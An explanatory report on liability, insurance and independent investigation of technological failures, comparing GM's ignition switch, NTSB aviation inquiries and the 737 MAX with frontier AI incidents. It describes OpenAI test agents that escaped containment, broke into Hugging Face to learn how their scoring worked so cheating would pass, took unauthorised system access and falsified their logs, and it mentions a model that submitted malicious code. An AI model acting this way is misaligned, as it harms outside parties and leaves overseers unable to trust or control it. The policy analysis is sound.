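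Changing the key would have cost less than a dollar a car, or under $2.6 million for all the recalled cars. The eventual bill was about 2,000 times larger. Assuming the change would have prevented most of the harm, it would have been worth making even if GM had put the chance of such a bill at only about 1 in 2,000.

Liability can only deter a harm that somebody at the company foresees. The damages were large enough to deter GM, but its engineers never weighed them properly because they had classed the stall as an inconvenience. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, similarly told the Senate that GM had focused on cost because its staff failed to understand that they were dealing with a safety defect.

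Ignorance doesn't explain why GM delayed the recall after spring 2012. By then its outside lawyers had warned the company that it might have to pay punitive damages. But the employees who delayed the recall would not have paid those damages themselves, and Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late. Prosecutors had charged no employees when they made their deal with GM, according to the Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*.

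One case can't show how well liability deters carmakers in general, because any defects GM fixed in time for fear of lawsuits never became scandals.

### Where AI liability stands

Under US product liability law, an injured person usually has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If that law doesn't apply, they may have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. So it matters whether a chatbot counts as a product, like a car, or as a service or a form of speech.

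In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so, as in the Melton case, no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old make similar claims about ChatGPT.

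Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", Tech Policy Press, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

Most of these cases concern harm to a chatbot's own users. An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, as Claude Mythos 5 might have done when it submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

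The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A maker can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. De Havilland would have struggled to use it, since the principles of metal fatigue were already well known. An AI developer might find it easier, because no established theory predicts what a model will learn in training. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to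 prove, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

American negligence law may discourage AI companies from rushing releases to match their rivals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats did, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a rushed release simply by showing that its rivals rushed too. Kierans and colleagues add that courts may treat voluntary safety standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

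Victims would still need evidence. Hood could buy a new switch and find old ones in wrecked cars. When a company serves a model over the internet, customers have no copy of it, and the company can change the model without changing its name. An expert can repeat Hood's comparison only if the company has kept the old version, and a court may first have to order it to hand over the weights and the records of conversations.

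#### What insurers cover

Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that most existing insurance policies don't mention AI. Brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by a chatbot giving false information, but insurers are adding more exclusions as losses grow. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

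### Why liability weakens for very large harms

A company cannot pay more than it owns and can borrow. GM went bankrupt in 2009, and a new company bought its main assets under a court order that shielded the buyer from many old claims. The new GM relied on that order in the ignition switch cases until a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it could not use the order against owners who had received no warning of the defect. Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pay that much, but that it would probably bankrupt many smaller AI companies. Trout considered the outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic uncertain.

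Causation is also hard to prove. Although the defect was known, GM won two of the early federal trials and the plaintiffs dropped another (Fortune, 2016). If criminals use AI to help build a weapon, victims may have to show which model helped and that the criminals would have failed without it. If AI agents from many companies interact and cause a financial crash, there may be no single model to blame.

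The effect of these limits is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe by Δp. The catastrophe would do H of damage, the company can pay at most A, and victims have a chance q of proving their case. The precaution then saves the company, on average,

Δp × q × (the smaller of H and A).

As a hypothetical example, suppose the precaution is a delay that costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The delay prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the company can pay only $50 billion and victims have an even chance of proving their case, the delay saves the company just $25 million in expected damages. A company that weighed only that saving against the cost of the delay would release the model without waiting. Expected damages fall short of expected harm whenever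 the possible harm is much larger than the company's assets.

After an unrecoverable failure, a company would have no damages to fear if nobody were left to sue or no court could enforce a judgment. Its managers may still care about the outcome because they would be among the victims, but that motive doesn't depend on liability.

Trout thinks competition distorts AI companies' incentives more than their inability to pay damages does. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if each company had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. For a young company losing money, falling behind rivals is a more immediate danger than a rare disaster. Competition encourages companies to fix frequent failures that annoy customers, such as false answers, but a rare catastrophe doesn't reduce sales until it happens.

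### Proposed remedies

#### Mandatory insurance

One proposal is to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. In the example above, $20 billion of accurately priced insurance on top of the company's $50 billion would raise the value of the delay from $25 million to only $35 million. To make a large difference, insurance would have to change how companies behave before an accident. An insurer, which has no model of its own to release, can inspect a developer, charge more for risky practices, refuse cover and pay for safety research.

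Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a professional interest in the idea but also sets out evidence against it. Insured companies may take less care because somebody else will pay. Insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Premiums are also difficult to set because frontier AI has no record of catastrophes to base them on. The 787's battery estimate was badly wrong even with a record of about 14,000 similar cells.

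#### Nuclear-style pooling

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks and is ideally owned by the AI developers. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor's operator buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, it has a reason to want the others to be careful.

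The act also caps the industry's liability. Kierans and colleagues see such a cap as a way to reward companies for adopting strict safety standards, but point out that it doesn't limit the harm. Victims or the government must bear any losses above the cap. Pooling also spreads the cost of one company's carelessness across its rivals, so it could weaken the incentive to take care unless the insurer can inspect each company and charge it according to its risk. And no pool can compensate people for an unrecoverable failure. Trout responds that the same precautions may reduce both insurable disasters and worse ones, if the two have similar causes.

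#### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a different approach. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly. The company would then pay before a catastrophe that might bankrupt it or stop the courts from working.

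Suppose that in the earlier example there are 100 such near misses for every catastrophe, and that the delay reduces both by the same proportion. The delay would then prevent 0.1 near misses on average. To make up the $975 million missing from the company's incentive, each near miss would have to cost it $9.75 billion in punitive damages, which a company with $50 billion could pay.

A court would have trouble justifying the figure. It depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, which nobody knows for AI. If the near miss had done $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 975 times that amount. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages are constitutional. Some of the most informative near misses would also lead to no punitive award, because they harm nobody. Mythos 5's malicious code, for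 example, did no damage that anyone could sue over.

Large penalties could also make near misses harder to learn from. Aviation keeps some investigators' findings out of court, partly so that people will speak openly about mistakes. GM left the word "stall" out of a bulletin just to avoid its regulator's attention. An AI company that expected to pay billions for each near miss would have a much stronger reason to keep its incident reports vague.

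## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation by invitation

Aviation eases this conflict by having a public accident investigation board look for causes and leaving blame and compensation to others. The board is separate from the regulator, the manufacturer and the courts. In the US it is the NTSB, which investigated the 787's batteries.

Frontier AI has no such board. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. No public body had a duty to find out why. Three outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, using the evidence OpenAI agreed to share.

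### The powers of a crash board

Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft and to establish the "cause or probable cause". The board chooses which road accidents to investigate.

The board's investigators may examine the wreckage and inspect a company's records and facilities. The board can also hold hearings, question witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over evidence. If somebody ignores a subpoena, the U.S. Code lets the board ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

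The board's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies. Those agencies can take part in it, but they can't help decide the cause. If the Attorney General finds signs that someone caused the accident on purpose, the FBI takes the lead, though the board may continue its own investigation.

The board doesn't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it makes the companies involved "parties" to the investigation. Boeing's engineers, for example, help examine a crashed Boeing. This gives a company with a lot to lose early access to the evidence. To limit the conflict of interest, the board bars lawyers and insurers from representing a party. A party may submit its own view of the cause, but it doesn't take part in the board's analysis.

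Two further rules encourage people to speak openly. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings to the public, only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, and people suing over a crash face strict limits on obtaining the rest. Federal law also bars them from using the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. A victim's lawyer can still use the facts that investigators gathered, such as measurements, but has to prove the cause independently. The public can read the report for free. If the board takes more than two years to finish it, it must explain the delay to Congress.

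### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB held a 33-hour public hearing that summer and concluded its investigation about a year after the crash. It made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

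The helicopter crew had failed to see and avoid the jet, but the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its account of the probable cause with the FAA. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed the route regularly and had not acted on earlier recommendations. It regulates airlines and also runs American air traffic control. If it had investigated the collision itself, its staff would have had to find fault with their own agency.

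#### Close calls that nobody acted on

Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter came close at the airport. On 85 of these, more than two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period without such a collision. By the 3 ÷ T bound, that record is consistent with a collision rate of up to one in about 315,000, or nearly one a year at that airport. The lack of crashes was therefore weak evidence that the airspace was safe, much weaker than the evidence of danger from the 85 very close passes.

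*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how FAA staff missed the danger even though the agency had access to the data. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress that one FAA system had automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near collisions, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's own controllers proposed moving or removing the stretch of route where the 2025 collision happened. They later asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because its chart standards used "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

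An investigation board doesn't solve this problem, because the warnings came years before there was a crash to investigate. The board could explain afterwards why the existing system for noticing trouble had failed. One of its recommendations is that the FAA define "close encounter" objectively and publish a database of close encounters, so that the count no longer depends on a reviewer's opinion.

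#### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB can't change a flight path or ground an aircraft. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which must reply but can reject them. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA declined to require more operators to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft and can warn pilots about them. The NTSB had been asking for wider use of this equipment since an earlier midair collision in Alaska.

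Some recommendations do get quick results. In March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the board urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route when aircraft were using certain runways, and the government acted at once. Others have taken much longer. In July 2026, Homendy complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps. On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced that four congressional committees had agreed on a bill. According to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), it would require military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace to carry systems that help pilots locate other aircraft nearby, except on high-security missions.

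Even subpoena power did not guarantee cooperation. Homendy says the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information investigators had requested, sometimes after agreeing to do so. Some current and former employees feared retaliation, and one air traffic safety specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

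OpenAI then ran its own investigation and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and describes the limits of the inquiry in unusual detail.

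The three originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. The company invited them back twice, which made six days in all. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the records.

#### What they could examine

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work.

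OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that had powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

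OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages.

#### Too much to read

OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. If each transcript had only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish one. Three people working full time would need about 11 years to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

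The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data when it drew a graph. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in its work, but they are not confident that they would have caught any.

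The records were partly unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, apparently to find out whether they could. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they might have missed larger ones that an agent had hidden successfully.

#### What the inquiry achieved

Despite these limits, the inquiry found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Many news accounts had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the investigators found that they could already produce those answers. A company that believed the news accounts might protect the answers without addressing the main motive.

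OpenAI did more than the law required, and Wijk and colleagues praise its openness. But they also write that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't have to consider this risk, because an airline cannot decline an investigation.

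### How the inquiry compares with a crash investigation

| | NTSB after a plane crash | Outside inquiry at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to investigate | the law requires it | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | the board decides | seven agreed questions, 18 days |
| Evidence | subpoenas that courts enforce | what OpenAI agreed to share |
| The machine | investigators examine the wreckage | no access to the main model |
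| Witnesses | may have to testify under oath | nine researchers, voluntarily |
| Analysis | board staff, without the maker | three people relying on an OpenAI model |
| Publication | free public report | OpenAI could redact it |
| Damages suits | board's report barred as evidence | no equivalent protection |
| Recommendations | the FAA must reply but may refuse | planned fixes out of scope |

The difference in staff is also very large. The NTSB (2025) asked Congress for $145 million and the equivalent of 445 full-time employees for the 2026 financial year. A staff of that size could have read the 1,300 transcripts, at a million tokens each, in about a month, although the board could never put all its employees on one case because they cover ships, trains, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft.

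A larger team would have had the same problem of access. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for their third and last visit. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point. If OpenAI had refused that visit, the team would have published a less accurate explanation. An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill may not know what is missing, and cannot force the company to supply it.

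In aviation, the NTSB accepts a manufacturer's help with the evidence but excludes the manufacturer from the analysis. The investigation at OpenAI also lacked this safeguard, because OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the analysis. A model from another company would have reduced the conflict of interest, though not necessarily the risk of shared blind spots.

### What AI investigators could do that crash investigators can't

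METR has proposed a much deeper inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which AI companies would track incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to read full transcripts, interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour, and run the models involved. The most thorough investigations would also include retraining a model with part of the data removed.

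These methods would give AI investigators some tools that Hall's team lacked. A flight recorder stores selected measurements and cockpit sounds, while an AI company can store everything an agent wrote and every command it gave. However, the records are only useful if they are complete and the agent cannot alter them. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some contained falsified entries. A developer could reduce both problems by immediately copying each entry to a separate machine that the agents cannot reach.

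Investigators can also repeat an AI failure, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it restarted Mythos 5 partway through an attack. This is harder when the failure involves many agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages before and during the Hugging Face attack, so a faithful rerun would need to recreate all of them and the systems around them. A small early difference, such as one agent missing a message, could change what the others did. Investigators might need many reruns to learn which events mattered, but they could change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a real crash.

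Retraining could reveal why a model has a dangerous tendency, as in the two-model experiment that Anthropic could run on Mythos 5. If investigators suspected that one set of training tasks had rewarded cheating, they could train one copy without those tasks and see whether it still cheated. To save money, they could start from a version saved before it trained on those tasks instead of repeating all the training.

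Such an experiment can also mislead. If two sets of tasks each teach the model to cheat, removing only one will leave the behaviour in place, so investigators who test the sets separately might wrongly clear both. They would have to remove both sets together. Even a clear result would apply mainly to the model tested. Engineers can use the theory of metal fatigue to extend findings to other designs, but AI investigators have no equivalent and may have to repeat the experiments for each new model.

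### The Uber crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has already investigated a crash involving a machine that learned part of its behaviour. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary, and it used machine learning to recognise objects. The NTSB chose to investigate and made Uber a party to the investigation.

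Its 2019 report found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, because they worried about false alarms, and had disabled the car's original automatic braking while their own system was driving.

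The board named the probable cause as the operator's inattention while she looked at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of operators. Uber changed the software after the crash and tested the new version on the data the car had recorded. According to Uber, it would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB could find useful causes without explaining every connection in a neural network, because people had written the rules about braking and discarded positions and had decided how to supervise the operator. A similar board could have used existing investigative methods to examine why OpenAI's monitoring failed. It would have had more trouble explaining why the agents would attack an outside company, since nobody wrote a rule telling them to. For that, it would have needed the training data and experts who could run METR's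 experiments.

### Why no law required an investigation

California's SB 53 law, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

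The wording of the law suggests why. It covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

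The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone, which rules out the first and third kinds, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents falsified records. But officials would have to decide that the falsification had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that.

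Aviation has a lower threshold for reporting. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight, even if everyone lands safely. A rule that required reports only after injuries would not cover the near misses that showed the danger in Washington.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI points out that the rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A regulator may therefore receive an explanation that no one outside the company has checked.

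### Proposals for compulsory investigations

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its brief also recommends extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use. A rule limited to products on sale would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as "not intended for release".

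The brief also proposes that governments specify which records developers have to keep and require more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures that investigators found, and someone would check that they carried out the plan. That goes further than the NTSB's recommendations, which the FAA can turn down.

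The proposal most likely to cause an argument is a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Companies might want this protection because a record of harm can help a plaintiff. After eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, its organisers have not seen companies share incidents as they had hoped, and they link this to the fear of lawsuits.

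Overly broad protection would have drawbacks. Lawsuits helped expose General Motors' faulty ignition switch, but could not have done so if the company had been able to shield its internal documents by reporting them. Aviation's rules offer a workable compromise, since they keep the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leave the underlying facts available. An AI law could likewise protect a company's report but not the logs.

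Some proposals would have states investigate AI incidents. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a guide from the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, on how an office in Utah's government could do this. A state office might handle a harmful chatbot well, but it would have more difficulty with an attack whose evidence lies in another state or country. This is one reason to give the job to a national board.

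Speed is a problem for any of these plans. The NTSB took about a year to investigate the Washington collision, and in a year an AI company may release several new models. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier. The NTSB works this way too, and issued urgent recommendations six weeks after the collision. An AI board could likewise warn other companies about a failure mode before knowing how training had produced it.

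#### The company behind the agents

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigations like the one at OpenAI start in the wrong place. They think calling agents "rogue" makes a company's decisions look like the acts of an independent machine. They list the decisions that came before the attack. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test need not be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. It made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

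OpenAI has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. As with the close calls in Washington, people saw these signals and carried on, which fits Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. An inquiry that began with the agents' reasoning in July could easily miss that pattern. Wijk and colleagues also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards at all under the agreed scope.

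Several public bodies are investigating the company's conduct, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general. They have legal powers that the three researchers lacked. But most are looking for broken laws, so OpenAI's staff have reason to answer cautiously, and the findings may never include a technical explanation that other developers can use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three of its own researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk.

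The objection is a good reason to widen an investigation beyond the models, but not to stop studying them. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled these agents, and describe the incident as a failure of conventional safeguards. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a company also needs to know what in its training makes agents look for a way out. The NTSB asked both kinds of question about Washington. It reconstructed what the helicopter crew could see and hear down to the last second, and listed the FAA's choice of route first among the causes.

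## The Boeing 737 MAX certification: what a regulator's powers are worth

An accident board can only recommend changes, so another body needs the power to impose them. In American aviation, the FAA can inspect factories, demand data, ground aircraft, fine manufacturers and refuse to approve a design. It had all these powers over the Boeing 737 MAX, but in March 2017 it approved the aircraft with a flaw that contributed to two crashes.

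### What the software did

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing fitted larger, more efficient engines, which changed how the aircraft handled. An aircraft stalls, losing lift, when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep. In some manoeuvres the MAX's nose tended to rise as it neared a stall, and without something to counter this, the aircraft might not have met the rules on handling.

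Boeing's remedy was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS acted again five seconds after they released it (FAA, 2020). It moved the stabiliser by the same amount each time, wherever the stabiliser already was. After several rounds, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling back on the controls.

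### How it became more powerful

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers would rarely experience. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

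The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, later reviewed the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), gives the speed of the movement as 0.27 degrees a second. At that speed, MCAS would have taken just over two seconds to reach the original limit, and it took about nine to reach the new one.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to a false activation within four seconds. By then the new version would have moved the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees, less than half as far as it could. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure,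 Boeing repeatedly cited the finding in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

### How Boeing rated the danger

The Indonesian report on the first crash, quoted by AirInsight, found that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". That rating is two classes below "catastrophic", so Boeing did not have to analyse the failure as rigorously. The investigators also found that the stronger version of MCAS moved the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

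For flight outside the normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, Boeing used the stricter class "hazardous", which allows one failure in ten million flight hours. It estimated that an aircraft would be in such conditions 1/1,000 of the time, and multiplied this by the chance that the system failed. The system could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

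The limit for normal flight was stricter, at 1 in 100,000, but still far looser than the limit for a catastrophic failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this multiplication is not standard practice, and that the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from guidance on choosing flight tests. The calculation also assumed that a false activation would be fairly harmless in normal flight. Both crashes began with a false reading shortly after an ordinary take-off. If Boeing had rated such an activation as catastrophic, the FAA's rules would have forbidden a design in which one failed sensor could cause it.

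Boeing had analysed sensor failures, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. It already rated that combination as catastrophic, so its engineers saw no need to update the analysis when they added MCAS. As a result, they missed how MCAS would affect a more likely event, the failure of a single sensor.

In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. Another also asked, and in June 2016 a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. An earlier version of MCAS, on an Air Force refuelling tanker, had better protection. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly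 because the tanker already had it.

### How the FAA handed over the review

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's organisation for this purpose. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was also responsible for Boeing's 747, 767, 777 and 787. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation regulators delegate work this way and does not consider it unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved.

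The FAA became less involved as certification of the MAX went on. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that parts of the plane met the rules. It had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016 and all of them by March 2017, according to a government review described in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the two main safety assessments that dealt with MCAS. In December 2016 it let Boeing approve one of them. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and in the same decision let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

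An FAA engineer who had reviewed a safety assessment and recommended delegating it did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, although the FAA's test pilots knew because they had flown with the new version. Boeing had revised its hazard assessment but treated the revision as an internal document and did not submit it.

The House committee found notes of a 2013 Boeing meeting at which employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training to fly the MAX. In March 2016, about three hours after Boeing managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let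 Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been strengthened, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times about the wider range of speeds at which MCAS worked, and that FAA staff had watched it operate in flight tests. The agency received much of the information, but in fragments sent to different groups. Several FAA certification engineers said they first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash.

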